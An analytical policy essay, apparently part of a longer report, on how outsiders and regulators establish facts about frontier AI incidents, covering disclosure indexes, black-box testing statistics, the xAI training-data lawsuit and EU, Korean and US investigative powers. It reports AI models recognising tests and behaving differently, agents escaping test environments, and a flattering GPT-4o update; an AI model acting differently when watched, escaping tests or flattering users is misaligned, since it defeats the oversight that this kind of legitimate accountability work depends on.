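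The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has tried fact-finding both with and without attribution (identifying who was responsible). Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, set up in 2014, could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. For a time, a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations handled attribution. In October 2017 it held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the following month Russia vetoed an extension of the joint body's mandate. In March 2019 the Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in Douma the year before, but it could not identify who was responsible.

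OPCW members had meanwhile voted, by 82 to 24, to let the organisation's staff identify perpetrators. In January 2023 a new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma. Its report used the same standard of proof as the earlier report on Douma and came nearly four years later. The team's first report, in 2020, had blamed the Syrian air force for three earlier attacks, which led members to suspend Syria's voting rights the next year.

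Who dropped a cylinder is as much a question of fact as what was in it. Governments may have political reasons to keep attribution out of a mandate, but they can't justify leaving it out by claiming that attribution requires a ruling on the law. Investigators of an AI incident should likewise be free to report whose model was involved and who was supervising it.

### Whether choosing the facts already takes a legal view

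Investigators choose which facts to collect, and that choice can favour one reading of a rule. An investigator who asked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but not how many employees used it, would have adopted OpenAI's reading of the framework without saying so. This danger is real in the North American procedure, where a 2003 report, summarised by the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, concluded that the governments' limits on scope had jeopardised the ability of four factual records to "fully expose the controversy at issue".

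The usual reply is that deciding what may be relevant takes much less legal judgement than deciding who is right. To include the number of employees, the investigator only has to accept that someone could reasonably argue it matters. She can collect the facts relevant to each side's reading, publish her list of questions for comment before she starts, and explain what she left out. She can also write "did not test" instead of "failed to test", which implies a duty.

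This reply is convincing if the investigator controls the scope, but not if the accused does, because a government or company that picks the questions can leave out the ones it would lose on. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting the accused write the terms of an investigation, but a weak one against fact-finding in general.

### Whether a record without a verdict changes anything

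Complainants usually want to hear that somebody broke the rules. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation acknowledged a perception that factual records "rarely respond to submitters' concerns". An AI campaign group that received two conditional findings might well feel the same.

Facts can be useful even when the verdict would have been "no breach". A ruling that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53 might have been correct and ended the matter. Instead, the published facts exposed the gap in the law, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that even OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then wanted it strengthened.

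The historical cases are less encouraging than they look. When Russia paid compensation for the Dogger Bank attack, it was already at war with Japan and in no position to fight Britain as well. American air accident reports matter partly because the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation the Board makes to the department, and the department's aviation regulator can impose rules on airlines. A record that nobody has to answer is easy to ignore, and it may even do some harm if a government can cite the inquiry as proof that it has dealt with the matter.

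The objection is largely right about a record that stands alone, but that doesn't mean fact-finders should deliver verdicts. If they did, developers and governments would resist them more, and findings both sides could agree on would become part of the dispute about the law. It would be better to require a response to the findings from an authority that can enforce the rule. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, California's Attorney General would have had to state within a fixed period which reading of the framework he accepted and whether he intended to act on it.

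## What outsiders can and cannot find out about a frontier model

An investigator with legal powers can demand a test log, but a complainant first has to give her a reason to do so. A complainant such as a campaign group has to build its case from what the developer publishes, how the model behaves in use, press reports, and what employees are willing to disclose. This evidence can often show what a developer promised or what its model did on a particular day, but it rarely shows what the developer did before release, which is the subject of most safety rules.

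### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the index has since changed many of its indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't show how much more secretive the industry became. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

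Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. The secrecy about compute makes it harder for complainants to show that a model is above the EU's or California's threshold, when they have to. AI21's 2024 figure of 6 × 10²³ operations was well below both thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. A developer could fairly object that this grade depends partly on whether it answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

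The Institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and struggles to tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. A low grade is therefore weak evidence of a breach. The grading sheets are more useful because they collect the public evidence on each company and list relevant provisions of the EU's code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

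A complainant can use an archived copy of an old framework to prove what a company promised at the time and what it later removed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. The companies can reply that they were free to change their pledges, which is usually a good answer under SB 53 if they published and justified the change. An old version helps to prove a breach only if the company departed from it while it was in force. Public web archives save pages at irregular intervals, so anyone who may want to complain later should save the framework on the day a model comes out.

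The most useful parts of a system card are the developer's admissions, such as OpenAI's about the limits of its internal monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex. Favourable claims are weaker evidence because the developer usually chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish.

Outsiders can seldom repeat the companies' tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but often leave out details needed to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This overlap matters because a model trained on the questions in a refusal test may refuse those questions but still answer similar ones.

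Developers often reply that outside experts also tested the model. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish auditors under contract to a developer from those with no contractual tie to it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some external testers. A complainant has good reason to ask what paid testers were allowed to examine and publish, though payment doesn't make a result wrong.

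### Incident databases, public discussions and insiders

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on press reports. An entry can show that someone publicly reported a harm by a certain date, which helps rebut a developer's later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. It doesn't prove that the model caused the harm. The developer can reply that the report names no version, that the user had bypassed the safeguards, or that the journalist misunderstood what happened. Comparing two companies by their number of entries can also mislead, because a chatbot with ten times as many users will probably get more entries even if it is equally safe.

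People sometimes report suspected breaches on the page where a developer shares its model. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for references to the AI Act. Among more than four million documentation pages, one million discussions and 73 million records of changes, they found a little over 1,500 that explicitly mentioned it. Only 73 discussions matched their search terms, and some of those were false matches. Users reported alleged violations in these discussions, but the researchers did not check whether the allegations were true. Such a post may show that the model's owner had a chance to learn of a problem, but it does not reach an authority unless somebody sends it there.

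Employees can leak the log of a test or the message in which a manager cancelled it. The developer may question whether a leaked document is authentic or complete, or reply that another team ran the test later. These are reasonable replies to a single document, and an outsider can't easily refute them, but an authority can if it learns from the leak which records to demand.

### What repeated tests can prove

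Most outsiders have only black-box access to a closed model, which means they can only send it questions and read its answers. Models normally generate text partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal nine times and a dangerous answer the tenth. A complainant therefore needs to know how many times to repeat a request.

Suppose a model gives a prohibited answer in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that none of n runs produces that answer is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent and n is 300, then 0.99^300 is about 0.05, and the tester has about a 95 percent chance of seeing the answer.

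| True rate of the behaviour | Seen at least once in 30 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A tester who sees no prohibited answers can use the same formula to work out how common they might still be. She finds the rate p at which n clean runs would happen only 5 percent of the time by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 1 percent. If a chatbot receives a million such requests a day, a rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 prohibited answers a day.

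A single authentic transcript proves that a model can give a particular answer, but no number of clean test runs proves that it never will. This favours a complainant who alleges that a model did something over a developer that claims its model never does. But few rules forbid a model from ever failing, so the developer can often concede that the transcript is authentic and argue that its safeguards were still good enough.

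A tester who finds only a handful of bad answers also can't estimate precisely how common they are. If she gets three in 300 runs, her best estimate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.9 percent. If the system card gives a rate of 0.5 percent, her result doesn't show that the developer misreported it, because at that rate about one in five such tests would produce three or more bad answers.

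Software that grades the answers can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 harmless runs, so someone has to read every flagged answer before the testers complain. Testers should also disclose how many kinds of behaviour they tested. If they try fifty and report only the worst, they make the model look less safe than it is, and the developer will probably find out.

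The runs also have to be independent, and repeating one question 300 times may not achieve this. If one phrasing in a hundred always triggers the prohibited answer and the other 99 never do, a tester who sends 300 randomly chosen phrasings has a 95 percent chance of triggering it. If she picks one phrasing at random and sends it 300 times, her chance is 1 percent. Clean runs are therefore evidence only about the kinds of question the tester asked, and an attacker will look for the ones she missed.

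Even perfect black-box tests can't show how the developer behaved. A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards failed against that request, but the developer may have known about it and relied on monitoring instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Hartmann and colleagues agree that black-box access isn't enough for a proper audit. If a complaint is about a missing test or an inactive monitor, black-box testing provides grounds for suspicion at best.

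### Changing versions and different settings

A test result applies to one version of a model in one setting. The setting includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything), the tools the model can use, and any filters on its answers. If one person uses a model through a chatbot and another uses the same model through a programmer's interface, they may get quite different results that are both accurate.

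Outsiders can't see much of how companies instruct and run their models. The Future of Life Institute found that, of the nine companies in its index, only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, and xAI publishes some system prompts. Companies can also run a compressed copy of a model to save money, which may alter its answers slightly. Wan and colleagues ask companies to disclose when they do this and to share a log of changes to each model.

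In late April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that the company began withdrawing the update within days. Anyone who tested ChatGPT that week and tried to repeat the test in May was using a different model under the same name. OpenAI announced the withdrawal, but a company can make a smaller change without telling anyone. A complainant who can't reproduce her result then has trouble connecting it to the release she is complaining about. The developer may reply that it can't reproduce the result either, and that may well be true.

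A tester should save the exact version name, the time, the settings and the complete conversation from every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. Many developers offer programmers dated versions that stay fixed until the company withdraws them, and these are better for testing than a consumer chatbot. If a second group repeats the test on the same day from its own account, the developer can't easily suggest that someone edited a screenshot.

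Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid the problem of changing versions. A tester can keep a copy for years, run it as often as she likes and let the authority repeat her work. But the developer may answer that its own product has filters the downloaded copy lacks.

Downloadable models are often poorly documented. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, a short description of a model and its limits. In another study, 100 model cards mostly contained technical details and left out most safety information. A missing document can still support a complaint if the law required the developer to publish it.

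### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Clues can include an oddly convenient password, a fictional company with no history, or the kind of moral dilemma that ordinary users rarely describe. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92.

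Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on a closed model because they lack access to its internal workings.

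A model's ability to detect tests weakens clean results more than bad ones. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests because they look like a test, the upper bound of 0.1 percent on its rate of dangerous answers applies to tests and may not apply to requests from criminals. A bad answer in a test still counts as evidence, although the developer may argue that the model was role-playing in an obviously fictional scenario. That defence is sometimes fair, but a tester can weaken it by making the task as realistic as possible.

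Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar fault. Their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers working with a university in West Virginia noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so evaluation awareness isn't evidence of fraud. As with the cars, records from real use, such as a customer's logs, are better evidence than a laboratory test, and downstream providers are among the few outsiders who have them.

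### Models used only inside the company

An outsider can't test a model that the developer hasn't released, and may not know its name, how many employees use it, or even that it exists. A complaint about internal use can therefore fail at every step, because the complainant can't show that the rule covers the model, when the use began, or what the model did.

Companies disclose little about how external tests of a model relate to its internal use. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to explain this, and it indicated that its external tests finished only "after some period of broad internal use". That timing isn't a breach unless a rule or the company's own framework required the external tests to come first, and the developer can reply that it had done its own tests by then.

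The Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. Until companies publish the dates of that evaluation and of the start of broad use, outsiders will mostly learn about internal models from employees, or from an accident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Redactions and terms of use

Redactions usually hide details that a complainant needs. If a company publishes a risk assessment but removes the results of one test, she knows that the company claims to have run the test, but can't judge whether the results supported releasing the model. She should ask the authority to read the redacted passage rather than assume that it hides a breach.

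Terms of use can prevent outsiders from testing a model. AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which a tester has to do to show that the safeguards are weak. The company may then close the tester's account, leaving her unable to repeat the test if somebody questions it. It may also threaten to sue her for breach of contract, although a breach doesn't make her evidence false.

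Social media companies have taken such disputes to court. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports on X Corp.'s attempt to revive its claims against two non-profits that had collected tweets to study hate speech. Judges questioned the company's claim for damages under contract law, and whether the groups could be liable for publishing true information. Their scepticism is encouraging for researchers, but copying public posts is milder than tricking a model into explaining how to make a weapon. A small group may also be unable to afford years of litigation, even if it is likely to win.

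A company can also withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Hartmann and colleagues note that Twitter became the most studied social network because it let researchers collect data freely, which it no longer does. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

### Why developers keep information back

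Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Explaining exactly how a company protects a model's weights, the large files of numbers that make the model work, would help thieves. Publishing the questions and correct answers from a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because the next model may be trained on them.

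Companies sometimes withhold more than these arguments justify. Knowing that a monitor was switched on by a certain date would help thieves little, and knowing which version of a model the company tested would not help anyone make a weapon. But these dates and version numbers would settle many complaints. A company could keep the contents of its tests secret and still publish when it ran them, on which version, and who checked the results.

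Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. Rivals would probably like to know which data a company bought and how it cleaned them, and the company may have spent heavily to learn what works. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and its models are not among the most capable, so it may have less to lose. Wan and colleagues found that companies serving business customers were consistently more open than the rest.

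### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing in court how far a state can require disclosure. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, obliges developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, when the company collected them, and whether it used data that another model had generated.

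California's AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose a model's weights, its design or the full contents of its training datasets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn the source of a dataset and the period it covers, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. This information would give her a lead, but it wouldn't prove that a company had used her drawing. AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. Mondaq writes that it is enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, at the Attorney General's discretion.

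xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that forced publication would take its property without compensation and violate its freedom of speech under the First Amendment.

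In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own too abstract to show that they differed from its competitors' datasets. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without going to court. xAI's fears therefore look exaggerated, though it may still have secrets worth protecting.

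Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models. States can regulate commercial speech more easily than political speech. xAI said that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting the data behind them, but the judge found nothing in the law's wording to suggest this.

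xAI appealed. In July, MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quoted the Attorney General's description of the summaries as "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an announcement by a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, summarises its brief in the case, which argues that the public needs more openness because large companies control the information about how their systems work. It is notable that a group devoted to the First Amendment takes this view.

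A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the ruling, and a defeat for xAI would settle only whether the law stays in force while the main case continues.

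The ruling could affect complaints about safety as well as data. LawAI, a research institute, expects it to matter far beyond AB 2013, because any law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. If xAI won on broad grounds, other companies might challenge those requirements, and complainants could lose the documents that most of their accusations rely on. If xAI lost only because it described its secrets too vaguely, the next company to bring a challenge would describe its own more specifically.

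### Protection for outside testers

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for outside testers in 2024, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as respecting users' privacy and reporting serious flaws before publishing them. They would also promise not to close those people's accounts. This second promise matters more in practice, because a tester who loses her account can't keep testing.

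Existing US legal protections for researchers fit AI testing poorly. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice may not count as security research. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue the tester or close their account.

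Criminals will claim to be researchers, and a company that sees someone asking for nerve agent recipes can't wait for a committee to decide whether she means well. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent reviewers could hear appeals from people whose accounts had been closed. The company could then suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it later if the reviewers found that the tester had followed the rules. A company could still reasonably require advance approval for tests on the most dangerous subjects, even though this lets it choose some of its critics.

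In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. A tester would record the affected version, the time, what happened and which policy the behaviour seemed to violate. The report could go to every company with the same problem, since a jailbreak for one model often works on others. A complainant could attach the form to her complaint, so the authority would know which version to ask about. The form would be more useful if it required both the number of runs and the number of failures.

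A tester who reports a flaw privately can lose the evidence for a complaint. The developer may fix the flaw within days and then truthfully tell the authority that the model no longer behaves that way. Some developers also pay for reports on condition that the tester keeps them confidential, which could prevent her from complaining at all. To preserve proof of a dangerous flaw while still giving the developer time to fix it, testers could send a dated copy of each report to an independent body at the same time. Developers could also change their confidentiality terms to let testers share reports with regulators.

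## What regulators can compel a developer to disclose

A campaign group can't make a developer reveal when it ran a safety test or which version of the model it tested, but the European Commission can. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine model providers that withhold this information. Authorities in South Korea and the United States can demand documents too, but the Korean fines are tiny and the American agencies need a court order if a company refuses. These powers are of limited help to complainants because regulators don't make public much of what they learn.

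### Information requests under the AI Act

The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission formally request the documentation that the Act already requires a model provider to write, and any other information needed to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

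Competition law suggests one limit on what regulators can ask. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and documents, even if they helped to prove a breach, but couldn't make it admit the breach. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could require a developer to say when it tested a model and to hand over the log, but probably couldn't require it to say whether its safeguards were inadequate. Information requests are therefore much more useful for settling questions of fact than mixed questions of fact and law.

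Regulators can't compel a company to disclose what it doesn't know. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that AI companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the Commission had learned of some incidents involving AI agents from the press.

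### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first requests on 24 August, not on 29 August as Mondaq states. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which rules out the later date. The 24 August date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. 29 August was a Saturday, and Mondaq's mistake may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

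Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had asked roughly ten companies with the most advanced models about safety, and roughly 20 others about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq's figure of more than 30 companies in the copyright group is therefore probably the total for both groups.

The Commission at first refused to name any recipient of its requests. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said they were "simple requests for information" and that talks with all the companies were continuing (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). Virkkunen later told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

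Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen described the Commission's safety questions. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and protect the buildings and machines it runs on. It also asked what access they give to external evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Officials can check the answers to most of these questions. TVN24 reports that the Commission enclosed guidance on how external evaluations should work. This guidance makes the answers easier to compare but also shows companies what a good answer looks like.

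Companies had to answer the Commission's letters, though the title "Simple request for information" made this less clear than it should have been. In cases about AI systems, as Mondaq explains, a company may ignore a simple request, and risks a fine only if it replies and misleads the Commission. Article 91 has no such exception for models. A provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had also said information requests would "become mandatory" in August. A company that had ignored the letter could still have complained that its title was misleading.

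Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. The Commission has not published the questions or the answers. It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Virkkunen said it had sent those questions the previous Friday, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the approach to October. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

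Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model that is still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This question matters for disclosure as well as for fines, because Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance with the Act. If the Act doesn't apply to an internal model, its developer has a good argument for refusing to answer questions about it.

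### Access to the model itself

Until August, the Commission could only ask developers for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a comparable offer.

Article 92 lets the European Commission require access to a model to evaluate it when a provider's answers aren't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted in July, this access may extend to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits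 that materially impede the evaluation.

These powers would remove most of the weaknesses of black-box testing. If a developer is suspected of having tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released, investigators with both sets of weights could check whether the files' digital fingerprints match. They may also "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. That might allow them to suppress the internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

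The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the provider could read the investigators' questions, work out what they suspected, and change the model before they finished. But providers also use logs to detect theft of their model weights, and logs help settle disputes about what a test produced. Investigators who ask a provider to stop logging should keep a complete record themselves.

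Even with employee-level access, an evaluation shows only what a model can do now, and the regulation contains no express duty to preserve old versions. The Commission still has to get the dates of pre-release tests from documents. Articles 91 to 93 also give it no power to question engineers or enter a developer's offices. According to Mondaq, it can do both in cases about AI systems, so it could interview engineers after a complaint about a chatbot, but not after one about the underlying model.

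The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier appointments by the Commission. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have been paid by a developer to do it. The provider can object to an expert, but it must prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, and even then the Commission can choose whether to end the appointment.

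The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 92 yet. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. Staffing may hold it back longer than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than the AI Office's entire staff in July 2026.

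### Corrective measures and fines

Once it has the facts, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before declaring that it sees no further grounds for action. This may well fix the problem faster than a fine would, but the Commission then does not need to determine whether the provider broke the law.

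The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach unless the provider can rebut it. This finding is provisional, so a complainant who presented it as proof would be overstating it. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because interim measures don't appear in the Act's own articles on models.

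Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies whether the provider intentionally or negligently breaches a duty, ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or disobeys an Article 93 measure. This is sensible, because companies would have a reason to hide a failed test if hiding it cost less than admitting it.

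The time limits for fines match those in the draft rules for AI systems. For continuing conduct, the five-year limit starts to run only when the conduct stops. Each information request restarts the period, so the August 2026 requests have given the Commission more time to act on whatever conduct they concerned.

### Fact-finding investigations in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives outsiders a more direct role in starting investigations. Article 40 lets the science and technology minister demand materials from an AI company, or send officials to investigate, when the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a report or complaint about one. The officials may enter the company's premises and examine its records. If they find a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

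The duties include labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of "high-impact" systems such as those used in medicine or hiring, and assessing and reducing risks from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A Korean campaign group could report a skipped risk assessment to a body with express legal power to investigate it. But the minister "may" investigate and doesn't have to, so the group can't force an investigation.

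For now, the ministry is unlikely to open a fact-finding investigation. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines, and said officials would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. This limit is a policy and not part of Article 40, so people can already file reports, but the ministry will probably respond to most of them by advising the company.

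The penalties will remain small even after the grace period. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and it applies to a company that ignores an order to stop or correct a breach. The Act as adopted doesn't list refusing to hand over documents among the grounds for a fine. A large developer with something to hide could easily decide that it would lose more by cooperating than by refusing.

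### Investigative demands in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission can issue civil investigative demands, which may require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. In November 2023 it approved a resolution letting its staff use these demands for ten years in investigations of AI products and services. Each demand has to concern a law that the FTC enforces, so the FTC couldn't use one to investigate whether a developer had breached SB 53, but it could request the test results behind a public claim that a model was safe.

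If a company refuses a demand for information, it isn't fined immediately; the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so if the subject is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The company can first petition the agency to cancel or narrow the demand, but these petitions normally become public, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has some reason not to file one.

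State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. Texas, unlike California, has linked these powers to complaints. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the attorney general to run an online complaint form. After receiving a complaint this way, the attorney general may demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with the measures used to evaluate it, its known limitations and how the company monitors it. The Act mainly prohibits building AI for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves, so a complaint about a missing safety test would rarely fall under it.

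A state that gets little from its subpoenas, as California says it did from OpenAI, can sue and ask a judge to order the company to produce the missing documents. The state's lawyers can also question employees under oath, which the Commission can't do in a case about an AI model. But the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer without going to court first, although the company can appeal.

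### What the complainant and the public learn

A complaint may lead the Commission to request the right information from a provider, but the Commission doesn't have to show the complainant the reply. If it never opens proceedings, there may be no decision to read. The accused company gets access to the file, but may use the documents only in that case and related ones.

The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, but Article 9 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission disclose information that a company calls confidential if it isn't, or if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The company has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The rule probably exists mainly to let the accused see the evidence, but its wording doesn't limit it to that purpose.

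Outsiders can also request documents, and cite the Ombudsman's finding on X's risk report if the Commission refuses on general grounds. The few people on the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes campaign groups as well as companies, get some information sooner. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). However, a complainant would not learn from a general briefing whether a test took place.

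American investigations are usually just as secret at first, and most material that companies hand over under an FTC demand is exempt from freedom of information requests. This changes if the authority sues, because it has to set out its allegations in a court filing.

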